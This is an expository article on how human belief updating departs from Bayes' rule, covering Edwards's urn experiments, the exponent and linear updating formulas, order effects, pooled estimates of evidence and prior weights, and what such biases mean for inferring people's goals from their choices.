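# Biased belief updating in humans, and what it does to inferences about their goals

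## Beliefs, goals and the Bayesian benchmark

Belief updating is the revision of an opinion in light of new information, as when a doctor reads a test result and becomes more or less confident in a diagnosis. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, specifies how much that confidence should change. Psychologists and economists have compared people's revisions with the rule since the 1960s, and have found that people depart from it in patterns that recur across experiments.

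These departures matter to anyone who infers what people want from what they do. Economists do this with purchases, and most people do it daily with friends and colleagues. Actions depend on beliefs as well as desires, so an observer who misunderstands how someone formed their beliefs may draw the wrong conclusion about what that person wants.

### Bayes' rule and Edwards's urns

Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses, A and B, is true. A person's prior, p(A), is the probability the person gives A before seeing some piece of evidence. The evidence counts as a signal, S, if its probability depends on which hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of A after the signal:

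p(A | S) = p(S | A) p(A) / ( p(S | A) p(A) + p(S | B) p(B) )

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds. Dividing the formula for A by the matching formula for B removes the long denominator:

p(A | S) / p(B | S) = ( p(S | A) / p(S | B) ) × ( p(A) / p(B) )

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is under A than under B. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the posterior log odds equal the prior log odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

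*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) describes a problem that the psychologist Ward Edwards posed in 1968. Two urns each hold millions of poker chips. In one, 70 percent of the chips are red and 30 percent are blue; in the other, the proportions are reversed. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. The task is to estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn.

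The probability of drawing eight red and four blue is 0.231 from the mostly red urn and 0.008 from the mostly blue one. There is a shortcut to the ratio. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so four of the reds cancel the four blues and the other four reds remain. That gives (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The prior odds are even, so the posterior is 97 percent. (A sample of 104 red and 100 blue chips would give exactly the same answer, which few people find obvious.)

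According to Edwards, most people intuitively answer about 70 or 80 percent. A single red chip would justify 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. Even 80 percent, or 4 to 1, is less than two red chips would justify. Treating a signal as weaker than it is, called underinference, is the usual direction of error in experiments of this kind.

### From beliefs to choices

Beliefs show up in behaviour only in combination with wants. The standard account of the combination is expected utility. A utility function U puts a number on how good each outcome is for the person, and the value of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the person's probabilities for the possible states of the world:

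EU(a) = Σ p(s) U(a, s), summed over the states s

A change in belief and a change in utility can have the same effect on behavior. Suppose someone loses one unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and ten by getting soaked. If they think the chance of rain is 30 percent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of three units, so they take it. If they think the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is half a unit, so they leave it. They would also leave it at 30 percent if getting soaked meant losing only two units, because the expected loss would then be 0.6 units.

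Nobody picks the better option every time, and models of choice usually allow for this with noisy-rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected utility:

P(a) = exp( β EU(a) ) / Σ exp( β EU(a′) ), summed over all available actions a′

With two options, the log odds of choosing one over the other are β times the difference in their expected utilities. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes this as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, the field that tries to recover people's goals from their behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer one justification in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If we know only how far someone's choices fall short of the best available reward on average, the noisy-rational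 formula is the distribution that assumes least beyond that.

The formula makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which seems right, but it cannot represent a person who errs consistently in one direction. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people depart from the optimum systematically, for instance by misjudging high and low probabilities, and that random errors cannot account for this.

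### Why Bayes' rule is the standard

The main reason economists give for treating 97 percent as the correct answer to Edwards's problem, and 75 percent as a mistake, has to do with keeping to one's own plans.

Suppose that before the draw a woman considers what she would do after each possible sample. Someone will offer her, for $90, a ticket that pays $100 if the urn is the mostly red one. She works out that after eight red and four blue chips the ticket would be worth $97 to her, so she plans to buy it if that sample comes up. It does, but her confidence that the urn is mostly red rises only to 75 percent. The ticket now seems worth $75 to her, and she turns it down, even though her plan already covered this sample and nothing else has changed.

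Bayesian updating rules this out. Before the draw, answering signal S with action a contributes Σ p(s) p(S | s) U(a, s) to expected utility. By Bayes' rule, this equals p(S) × Σ p(s | S) U(a, s). Since p(S) is the same for every action, the action that looks best in the plan also looks best under the Bayesian posterior.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call this property dynamic consistency and regard it as the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Conversely, if people maximise expected utility, respond to evidence by adopting new probabilities, and always keep to their earlier plans, then the new probabilities must be the Bayesian ones. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proves the link from a small set of axioms. However, the link depends on expected utility. Hanany and Klibanoff study people who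 hold a set of priors and judge each option by its worst case, and applying Bayes' rule to every prior in the set can lead these people to abandon their earlier plans.

*What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) reviews four further philosophical arguments for Bayesian updating. One is that a person who plans to update in some other fixed way can end up making two decisions, one before the evidence and one after, that together leave the person worse off whatever happens. Another is that people should expect their own Bayesian posteriors to guide their later choices best. These arguments apply directly only to plans and dispositions. Applying them to what someone actually does with a piece of evidence requires an extra premise, for example that a person who has made a plan is bound to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* adds the objection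 that arguments from betting losses give a practical reason for a rule about belief, where many philosophers wanted a reason to do with truth.

The case for Bayes' rule is strong enough to make it a sensible benchmark, but the rule does not specify what prior beliefs a person should start with. Under subjective Bayesianism, any coherent prior is acceptable, so a person can follow the rule exactly while starting from beliefs that the facts do not support.

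### Inferring goals from choices

Goal inference takes the account of choice above and runs it backwards. The observer begins with several candidate utility functions, asks how probable the observed action would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(U | action) ∝ P(action | U) × P(U)

Suppose the observer in the umbrella example does not know whether a soaking would lower the walker's utility by two units or ten, and considers the two equally likely. If the walker thinks the chance of rain is 30 percent and β is 1, a walker who hardly minds getting wet would carry the umbrella 40 percent of the time, and one who hates it would do so 88 percent of the time. Seeing the umbrella therefore raises the observer's probability that the walker hates getting wet from 50 to 69 percent. If the walker is instead 90 percent sure of rain, one who hardly minds getting wet would carry the umbrella 69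 percent of the time, and one who hates it almost always would. Seeing the umbrella then raises the observer's probability only to 59 percent. The observer cannot calculate either probability without a figure for the walker's belief about rain.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's goals from sequences of actions. The human model is the observer's set of assumptions about how goals and beliefs produce actions. Jeon and colleagues show that this kind of inference applies widely. For example, a person who switches a robot off has implicitly chosen that over letting it carry on, and the robot can treat the choice as evidence about what the person wants.

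### Tracking a hidden state

The umbrella example involves a single decision. More often, people act, see something, revise their beliefs and act again, without ever directly observing the thing they care about. The usual formal description of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a compact account of it. The agent keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. After each action, it works out where the action would probably have led from each possible state, then reweights the results by how well they fit what it observes. The reweighting is Bayes' rule, with the results of the first step as the prior.

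Their example has four squares in a row. The third holds a goal that the agent would recognise on arrival, and the other three look alike. The agent initially assigns a probability of 0.333 to being in each of those three. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west, and a wall at either end keeps it in place. The agent moves east and does not see the goal. From square two it would very probably have reached the goal, so that starting point becomes much less likely, and the agent's belief over the four squares becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After another move east without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is in the fourth square, against the eastern wall, although it has observed only that it was not at the goal after either move.

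A properly computed belief state holds everything in the agent's past that bears on its current state, so the agent can discard the rest of its history. But an error in one update then becomes part of the prior for the next. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, oddly, the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. This does no harm as long as the agent's model of the world is correct, because the believed reward is then the true expected reward, but the two can differ if the model is wrong.

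People are good at interpreting this sort of behaviour in others. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed participants an animation of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots, where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks might park. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants inferred both a desire and a false belief from this walk. They judged that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected the Mexican truck to be in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

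Baker and colleagues reproduce such judgments by inverting a POMDP. Their model multiplies the probability of what the student sees given where he stands, the probability of his new belief given his old one and what he sees, and the probability of his next step given his belief and desires. It uses Bayes' rule for the second probability and noisy-rational choice for the third.

### Four ways to reach a locked door

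Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider an agent that takes a puzzling detour on the way to eat. The agent may have been heading to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. There is more than one way it could have failed to know this, and a numerical example helps distinguish them.

Suppose the shop opens on half of all Mondays. Its windows are dark on 90 percent of the evenings when it is closed and 10 percent of the evenings when it is open. A diner passes on the bus one Monday evening and sees dark windows, so the chance that the shop is open is 10 percent. A meal is worth three times the trouble of walking back, so she should go only if that chance is better than one in three. She goes anyway and finds the door locked.

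She may have started from a wrong prior but updated it correctly. She has only eaten there on Fridays and is 99 percent sure that it opens every evening. The dark windows cut her odds from 99 to 1 down to 11 to 1, which still leaves her 92 percent confident.

Or she may have a wrong model of how the world works. She knows that the shop opens on about half of Mondays, but thinks the owner always keeps the lights low, so she learns nothing from dark windows. She still puts the chance that the shop is open at 50 percent, as Bayes' rule requires given her belief about the lights.

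The diner could instead be using a wrong updating rule. She knows the opening record and what dark windows mean, and could give both figures if asked, but her confidence still falls only from 50 to 40 percent.

Finally, there may be nothing wrong with her beliefs. She puts the chance at 10 percent and would rather go home, but absent-mindedly turns the wrong way at the corner. This is noise in her choice, and on most other Mondays she would have gone home.

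A calendar on the shop door would help the diner with the wrong prior, and an explanation of the lighting would help the one with the wrong model. Neither would help the diner who already has the facts but underuses them. Benjamin makes a similar distinction. He uses "bias" for every departure from correct reasoning about probability, but separates mistaken beliefs about how a process works, such as the belief that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads, from failures to understand or apply a statistical principle. The type of error can affect who makes it and whether it can be corrected.

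Evans and colleagues warn against treating every departure from the optimum as noise, using the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer whose model treats systematic lapses as random may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Their method infers an agent's prior, impatience and level of noise along with its preferences, which accounts for many human failings. But its agents revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the student in Baker and colleagues' model does, so neither model can represent the diner who knows what dark windows mean but stops revising their belief at 40 percent.

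## Ways to write down a biased update

The diner who saw dark windows lowered her confidence too little, from 50 to only 40 percent. Economists use two main formulas to measure this kind of error. One puts exponents on the terms of Bayes' rule, and the other averages the old belief with the correct new one. Either formula can describe her single update exactly, but they give different predictions of what she will believe after stronger evidence, or after more of it.

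### The exponent rule

The economist David Grether ran the first economics experiments on belief updating in 1980. As Benjamin points out, the formula that now carries Grether's name is implicit in the regression he used to analyse them:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

The exponent c is the evidence weight and d is the prior weight. When both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns the exponents into multipliers:

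log posterior odds = c × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(prior odds)

This form is convenient for experiments because a researcher can vary the evidence and the prior odds across problems, record people's answers, and estimate c and d as the two slopes of a linear regression.

At c = 0 a person ignores the signal. Between 0 and 1 the person underinfers, so with c = 0.5 a signal that favours a hypothesis by 9 to 1 counts as only 3 to 1. Above 1 the person overinfers, so with c = 2 the same signal counts as 81 to 1. The prior weight, d, acts on the prior odds in the same way. At d = 0 the person starts every update from even odds, whatever they believed before. Values between 0 and 1 describe base-rate neglect. Values above 1 mean the person overweights the prior, which Benjamin finds so rare in experiments that it has no accepted name.

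The diner's prior odds were even, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so d has no effect on her update. Dark windows are nine times as likely when the shop is closed, but her odds that it was open fell only from 1 to 2/3, so c is about 0.18. If a signal is equally likely under both hypotheses, c has no effect, and any change in belief comes from the prior weight d.

A person can show both underinference and base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to new information and to old. Benjamin notes that researchers sometimes write as if only the balance between the two mattered. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, use the example of a disease that affects 5 percent of the people tested, and a test that is right 90 percent of the time whether or not the person is ill. After a positive result, the correct probability of illness is 32 percent. A patient with c = 0.8 and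 d = 0.5 treats the 9-to-1 evidence as 5.8 to 1, and the 19-to-1 odds against illness as about 4.4 to 1, so she arrives at 57 percent. Her estimate is too high even though she underweights the test, because she underweights the rarity of the disease by more. After a negative result, the test and the base rate both point away from illness, so both errors raise her estimate. She puts the chance of illness at 4 percent, when it should be 0.6 percent.

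If c and d are equal, the person's log odds are the Bayesian log odds multiplied by c, so when both are below 1, the person's answer is closer to 50 percent than the correct answer is. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) shows that such a person behaves like someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly to a distorted prior.

Many authors call the exponents α and β, but the meanings of these symbols vary between papers. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, uses α for the prior weight, while *An Information-Theoretic Foundation for the Weighted Updating Model* (2016) uses it for the evidence weight.

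### The linear rule

The other formula works on probabilities directly:

belief = w × prior + (1 − w) × Bayesian posterior

At w = 0 the person is Bayesian, and at w = 1 nothing changes the person's mind. The diner's belief should have fallen from 50 percent to 10 percent but fell only a quarter of the way, to 40 percent, so her w is 0.75.

The rule comes from *Non-Bayesian updating* by Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), where it is one case of a broader model of temptation. Their agent decides in advance, with some detachment, what each possible observation would mean, and she continues to think this view is correct. But when an observation arrives, she is tempted to read it differently. After a run of bad signals, she may think another bad one is likelier than she had judged beforehand. Resisting the temptation takes effort, so she acts on a compromise, a weighted average of the two beliefs.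 She foresees this, so she may prefer to have fewer options later. The model is about behaviour in general, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly address the laboratory evidence. *Bias Detection via Signaling* by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) adopts the linear rule because its single number, w, describes how strongly someone sticks to a prior. The paper cites experiments by Tang and Ho in which people's updates came close to this rule.

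The Bayesian posterior can also be averaged with a belief other than the prior. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) defines a family of "anchored" rules, which pull the posterior toward any fixed belief. When that belief is the prior, the rule produces underreaction.

Edwards's urn problem shows how far the two formulas can differ. Eight red chips and four blue ones give a likelihood ratio of about 29.6. With c = 0.5 the person takes the square root, 5.4, and ends at 84 percent. With w = 0.5 the person stops halfway between 50 and 97 percent, at 73 percent. The gap depends on the strength of the evidence:

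| Red chips minus blue chips | Bayes' rule | Exponent rule, c = 0.5 | Linear rule, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 84% | 73% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 97% | 75% |

The two formulas give nearly the same answer when the evidence is weak. When it is strong, the exponent rule still approaches certainty, but under the linear rule this person cannot go past 75 percent after one sample, however large. If a researcher fitted the exponent rule to someone who followed the linear one, c would fall from 0.48 in the first row to 0.16 in the last. One answer is not enough to tell which formula is right, because either can fit it. The usual replies to Edwards's problem, 70 to 80 percent, fit a c between 0.25 and 0.41 or a w between 0.36 and 0.57.

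The linear rule handles conclusive evidence badly. Suppose the diner, now at 40 percent, tries the door and finds it locked, which could not happen if the shop were open. Under the exponent rule, her belief that it is open drops to zero for any c above 0. Under the linear rule with w = 0.75, she still thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is open. The linear rule can also give impossible probabilities when w is negative, which is how it represents overreaction. In Edwards's problem, a w of −0.5 gives a "probability" of 120 percent, so w can be only slightly negative when the evidence is strong.

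Uninformative evidence is a problem for the exponent rule but not for the linear rule, which correctly leaves belief unchanged. With d = 0.5, the exponent rule takes someone from 90 percent to 75 percent after a signal that carries no information. Some people do behave this way. Benjamin and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Griffin and Tversky told participants that a coin had a 90 percent chance of favouring heads 60 to 40 and otherwise favoured tails by the same margin. Five heads in ten spins cannot distinguish the two cases, yet after seeing that result the median participant's confidence dropped to 60 percent. Other studies have found no such effect. In one by Labella and Koehler, for example, people's beliefs did not change when they saw beads of a colour that was equally common in both boxes.

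### Several signals in a row

Most beliefs rest on more than one observation. Suppose that a person's belief after each signal becomes the prior for the next, and write λ for a signal's log likelihood ratio and L for the person's log odds. Under the exponent rule,

L₁ = cλ₁ + dL₀

L₂ = cλ₂ + dL₁ = cλ₂ + cdλ₁ + d²L₀

and so on. A signal that arrived k steps ago has the weight c·d^k, and after n signals the original prior has the weight d^n. With c = 0.8 and d = 0.5, the latest signal counts for 0.8 of its true value, the one before it for 0.4, and the one before that for 0.2. Benjamin and colleagues, who work through the case of c = 1, stress that this differs from forgetting. Their example is someone who interviews five employees to find out whether at least half of them support a manager's strategy. At the third yes she becomes certain, which she could not do without remembering the other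 two.

If every signal is the same, the weights form a geometric series, and the log odds level off at

cλ / (1 − d)

One red chip from Edwards's urns has a λ of 0.85. With c = 0.8 and d = 0.5, the limit is 1.36, or odds of 3.9 to 1. A person who starts at 50 percent and draws only red chips moves to 66, 73, 77 and 78 percent over the first four draws, and never passes about 80. A Bayesian would reach 99.98 percent after ten red chips.

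Someone who starts above the limit moves down to it. If they are 90 percent confident, one more red chip lowers their confidence to 86 percent, even though the chip supports what they already believe. Benjamin and colleagues call this the extreme moderation effect, and find some evidence of it in a problem that Bar-Hillel published in 1980. Eight urns in ten were mostly blue, and three of the four beads drawn were blue. The correct probability that the urn was mostly blue was 97 percent. The most common answer, given by 14 of 54 participants, was 75 percent, which is lower than the 80 percent they started with.

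The ceiling comes entirely from d. When d = 1, every signal keeps the same weight c, and underinference only slows learning. At c = 0.5, a person needs twice as many chips as a Bayesian to become equally sure. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that this kind of updater ends up with the same belief as a Bayesian, and notes that some statisticians recommend setting c below 1 to protect against wrong models. When d is below 1, beliefs never settle. Benjamin and colleagues show that the person's opinion keeps moving with the latest few signals, and that a chance run of signals favoring either hypothesis can bring back a strong belief in it.

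### Order and grouping

Because recent signals count for more when d is below 1, the order in which they arrive affects the final belief. So does the way a person groups them. In Benjamin's terms, people are "acceptive" if they update on each batch of signals as it comes, and "pooling" if they go back to their original prior each time and update on everything seen so far. A Bayesian gets the same answer both ways. Edwards's twelve chips show what happens to everyone else:

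| How the twelve chips arrive | Bayes' rule | Exponent rule, c = 0.8, d = 1 | Exponent rule, c = 0.8, d = 0.5 | Linear rule, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 97% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| One by one, red chips first | 97% | 94% | 23% | 73% |
| One by one, blue chips first | 97% | 94% | 79% | 85% |

The person with d = 0.5 who sees the red chips first ends up fairly confident of the wrong urn, because the last four chips are blue. If this person saw the same chips all at once, they would be almost as sure of the right urn as a Bayesian would be.

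Only two experiments have directly tested whether the grouping of signals matters. Kraemer and Weber showed some participants three signals of one kind and two of the other in a single sample, and showed others the same signals as two separate samples. The average answers differed, though only marginally. Shu and Wu found that people who saw ten signals one at a time reached different conclusions from people who saw them in twos or fives. Both results count against pooling. Benjamin tentatively concludes that people update on each batch as it comes, but notes that nobody has tested this claim. Benjamin and colleagues mention a third possibility, that people collect information passively and update only when they have a decision to make, so that each batch would effectively be whatever arrived between two decisions.

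The exponent rule with a fixed d below 1 also predicts only one kind of order effect, in which late signals count most. Experiments do find this, but several have found that the earliest signals count more than those in the middle, which no constant d below 1 can produce. *An Information-Theoretic Foundation for the Weighted Updating Model* lets the weights vary over time to fit such patterns, which also makes the formula harder to refute.

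Kobayashi, following Cripps, calls an updating rule "divisible" if it gives the same result whether a person processes signals together or one by one. The exponent rule is divisible only if d = 1, and the linear rule only if w is 0 or 1. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes divisible rules as essentially Bayesian, in that the person distorts the prior, applies Bayes' rule, and then reverses the distortion. For someone with c = 0.5 and d = 1, this means doubling the prior log odds, adding the signal's full log likelihood ratio, and halving the total.

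Other people can exploit someone whose update rule is not divisible. Kobayashi considers a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the judge neglects base rates, the prosecutor can gain by opening with an uninformative presentation, because the judge's belief will still move toward 50 percent. With d = 0.5, three such presentations would raise the judge's belief in guilt from 20 percent to 46 percent. With enough of them, the prosecutor could secure a conviction almost every time. Kobayashi finds this implausible in some contexts, and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different rule. This is a good reason not to run the exponent rule for hundreds of steps when the experiments supporting it lasted only ten steps.

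People can also group hypotheses in different ways, which can change the result. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 50 percent and then sees an uninformative signal. With d = 0.5, A stays at 50 percent if she weighs it against a single alternative, but falls to 41 percent if she splits that alternative into two versions at 25 percent each. Benjamin and colleagues accept that this is a nuisance for modellers but consider it realistic, because people in other experiments do assign more total probability to an event when someone spells out its parts.

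### Expected beliefs and other broken properties

If a patient about to take a test is a Bayesian, the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, equals her prior. If she expected to be more worried after the test, she would already have reason to be more worried. Chen and colleagues state this equality as part of what economists call the splitting lemma.

In the disease example, 14 percent of results are positive and 86 percent negative. A Bayesian patient goes from 5 percent to 32 percent or to 0.6 percent, and the weighted average is 5 percent. A patient with c = 1 who ignores the base rate goes to 90 percent or 10 percent. Her average is 21 percent, and she becomes more worried whatever the result. Underinference alone also breaks the property. With c = 0.5 and d = 1, the possible posteriors are 14 and 1.7 percent, which average 3.4 percent, so this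 patient's worry declines on average. In both cases, an outsider who knew the exponents could predict the average change in the patient's belief before the test.

Under the linear rule, the average updated belief still equals the prior. With w = 0.5, the patient's probability moves from 5 percent to either 19 or 2.8 percent, which average 5 percent when weighted by how likely each result is. Each possible change is half the correct size, so the changes still cancel out.

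When people update by Bayes' rule, the probability they give to the true hypothesis rises on average. In *Non-Bayesian Learning*, Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010) show that the same holds for the linear rule. They prove that people with a positive w (underreactors) eventually forecast accurately, provided they gave the truth some chance at the start and w does not come arbitrarily close to 1. People with a negative w may instead become certain of something false. The proof for underreactors also requires that w does not depend on the latest signal. If it does, as when people discount unwelcome news, even underreactors can converge on a falsehood.

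Models also differ on whether people foresee their own errors. The agent in Epstein and colleagues' 2008 model foresees them. Benjamin and colleagues assume that people who neglect base rates expect to update correctly in future, but they know of no evidence on the question.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, sort updating rules by which properties of Bayes' rule they give up, and the exponent and linear rules give up different ones. One property concerns uncertainty about where a signal came from. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely, and a signal came from one of two equally likely sources. The first source gives the signal with probability 1 under A, 0 under B and one half under C, and the second with probability 0 under A, 1 under B and one half under C. Before a person knows the source, the signal is equally probable under all three hypotheses, so if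 she uses the exponent rule with c = 0.5, she leaves C at 33 percent. Once she learns the source, whichever it is, she raises C to 41 percent. A bookmaker could buy a $100 ticket on C from her for $35, tell her the source, and sell it back to her for $40. Someone using Bayes' rule or the linear rule would keep C at 33 percent throughout.

The linear rule fails in a different way. The odds between A and B should change only according to how probable the signal is under A and under B, but under this rule they also depend on how probable it is under C. Suppose the signal has probability 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B, with the same three equally likely hypotheses. With w = 0.5, the odds of A over B become 1.63 if the signal is impossible under C, and 1.41 if it is certain under C. The exponent rule gives (7/3)^c in both cases.

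Like Bayes' rule, both rules use only the ratio of the signal's probabilities under the two hypotheses, so a signal with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent has the same effect as one with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 percent. People apparently respond to more than the ratio. Noor and Yang report an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which people updated less, on average, when the signal was rarer under both hypotheses. One might expect this of people who doubt what they have been told about the source, but no choice of c, d or w would reproduce it.

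### What the weights describe

Benjamin uses c and d only to describe how answers deviate from Bayes' rule in a given problem, not as fixed traits of a person. His formulas for repeated updating allow c to depend on the number of signals in the sample, because people underweight large samples more. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) states Grether's idea more generally, as one distortion of the prior and another of the signal's probabilities. Powers are a convenient way to write these distortions, but each could take other forms. Another version, which matters for overreaction, lets the weight on a signal depend on the signal's strength.

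The prior weight, d, can also vary with circumstances. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how confident people were in their prior beliefs. The estimated d was about 0.11 higher in the high-confidence condition than in the low-confidence one, and the difference was larger when the signals were less accurate.

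## Underweighted evidence and neglected priors in urn experiments

Most estimates of the evidence weight c and the prior weight d come from experiments that resemble Edwards's urn problem. Participants learn what two containers hold and how likely each is to be in use, see some draws, and state a probability. The experimenter controls every quantity in Bayes' rule, so the correct answer can be calculated. People usually give too little weight to both the draws and the prior, but the size of each error depends heavily on the details of the problem.

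### The bookbag and the poker chips

Edwards reached this design by simplifying a much harder one. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a report to the US Air Force, describes a first experiment with four hypotheses, twelve possible observations and a display of 48 probabilities. Participants' answers were too high when the correct probability was low, and too low when it was high. Edwards called this conservatism. The task's complexity might have caused it, so his group eventually cut the problem down to two hypotheses about the share of red poker chips in a bookbag of red and blue ones, and found a smaller bias in the same direction.

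The answer scale was another possible cause of conservatism. Probabilities stop at 0 and 100 percent, and people may dislike giving answers near either end. Edwards's group therefore had some participants state odds aloud and others set them on a logarithmic scale. Both sets of participants were less conservative than people who answered in probabilities, but still clearly conservative.

In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) reported three experiments in which participants inferred which bag chips came from. Underinference was weaker when each chip was weaker evidence of which bag it came from, and it stayed constant as the number of chips grew. Paying people for accuracy led to more learning and reduced the differences between participants. Phillips and Edwards reported that prior probabilities had no effect on conservatism. However, Benjamin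 points out that their first experiment also contains early evidence of base-rate neglect, which researchers largely ignored for several years.

Psychologists published dozens of these experiments between 1964 and 1973, then mostly moved on to the realistic written scenarios that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had made popular. Grether brought urn experiments into economics in 1980 without mentioning the earlier work. He told Benjamin that early drafts had cited it, and that he recalled a referee asking him to remove the references.

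### How large the two weights are

Benjamin pooled the results of 16 papers that all used two containers with mirror-image contents, such as 70 percent red in one and 70 percent blue in the other. When both containers are equally likely at the start, d has no effect, so he could estimate c by comparing participants' log odds with the correct log odds. The table gives his estimates, with standard errors in brackets, for experiments in which participants saw all the draws at once.

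| | All experiments | Paid experiments |
|---|---|---|
| c, all sample sizes | 0.20 (0.063) | 0.38 (0.028) |
| c, one draw only | 0.70 (0.057) | 0.86 (0.078) |
| d | 0.60 (0.066) | 0.43 (0.086) |

In Edwards's problem, where the correct answer is 97 percent, a c of 0.20 gives 66 percent and a c of 0.38 gives 78 percent. These figures exaggerate how little people learn from an ordinary piece of evidence, because problems with very strong evidence influence a regression slope most and are also where people underinfer most. After a single red chip, the correct answer is 70 percent, and the one-draw estimates imply answers of 64 and 67 percent. The paid estimate for one draw rests on only seven problems and is less than two standard errors below 1. Benjamin still concludes that people underinfer from single signals on average, partly because nearly all the comparable experiments outside his sample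 also found this, though several found only a slight effect.

The prior weight, d, is harder to measure, because a mistake about the evidence can look like a mistake about the prior. Benjamin and colleagues illustrate this with Griffin and Tversky's experiment, in which a coin favoured either heads or tails by 60 to 40. In one condition, the prior probability of a heads bias was 67 percent, and eight of ten spins came up heads. The median answer was 83 percent, when it should have been 96. A researcher who assumed that participants read the evidence correctly would estimate d at −1.27, as if participants had treated a prior favouring heads as evidence for tails. But participants who started from even odds had answered only 80 percent after seeing the same spins. Assuming that the spins had the same effect on participants in both conditions, the estimate of d is 0.24.

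Benjamin's pooled estimate uses the same idea. He estimates from the equal-prior problems how strongly people respond to each kind of sample, subtracts that response from their answers to the other problems, and compares the remainder with the prior odds. A d of 0.60 means people treat a prior of 90 percent as if it were 79 percent, and a d of 0.43 means they treat it as if it were 72 percent. People underused the prior in five of the papers that varied it and overused it in two.

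Paid participants seem to use evidence better and priors worse than unpaid participants. Payment may not be the cause, because the paid and unpaid results mostly come from different experiments with different problems, and it would be odd for money to have both effects. Still, the comparison makes it hard to attribute either error to lack of effort alone.

When people see signals one at a time and answer after each, researchers can estimate both weights from how the answers change. In the eight papers that did this, estimates of c range from 0.25 to 1.23, with a weighted mean of 0.53 (standard error 0.012). Estimates of d range from 0.51 to 1.88, with a mean of 0.88 (0.009). The prior in these experiments is mostly the participant's own previous answer, so Benjamin and colleagues take the estimates of d as some evidence that people neglect beliefs they have formed themselves, as well as statistics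 an experimenter gives them.

Over a long run of signals, a d of 0.88 and one of 0.60 lead to very different levels of confidence. With c at 0.53, a person who draws only red chips from Edwards's urn levels off at 98 percent confidence if d is 0.88, but at 75 percent if d is 0.60. Ordinary regression can also distort the sequential estimates, because people differ in their weights and their earlier answers contain errors. Two of the papers corrected for this and got similar results.

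Averages can also hide large differences between participants. In several sequential experiments, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer at all after a signal. Coutts concluded that these people accounted for all the underinference in his data. Other researchers excluded such participants and still found that the rest updated less than Bayes' rule requires.

### Sample size, proportion and diagnosticity

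Kahneman and Tversky gave different groups of people a problem about two decks of cards. Two thirds of the cards in deck A were marked a and the rest b, and deck B had the opposite mix. Someone had picked a deck at random and drawn some cards, two thirds of which were a's. Only the number of cards drawn differed between the groups. The last column below shows the c that each median answer implies.

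| Cards drawn | Correct probability of deck A | Median answer | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a's and 2 b's | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 a's and 4 b's | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 a's and 20 b's | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

The correct answer depends on how many more a's than b's there are, which is 2, 4 and 20 in these samples. Participants seem to have looked at the proportion of a's instead, which is the same in all three. Evans and Dusoir asked students whether 8 heads and 2 tails or 70 heads and 30 tails gave better evidence that a coin favoured heads. In comparisons of this kind, more than two thirds made the same mistake and chose the sample with the higher proportion.

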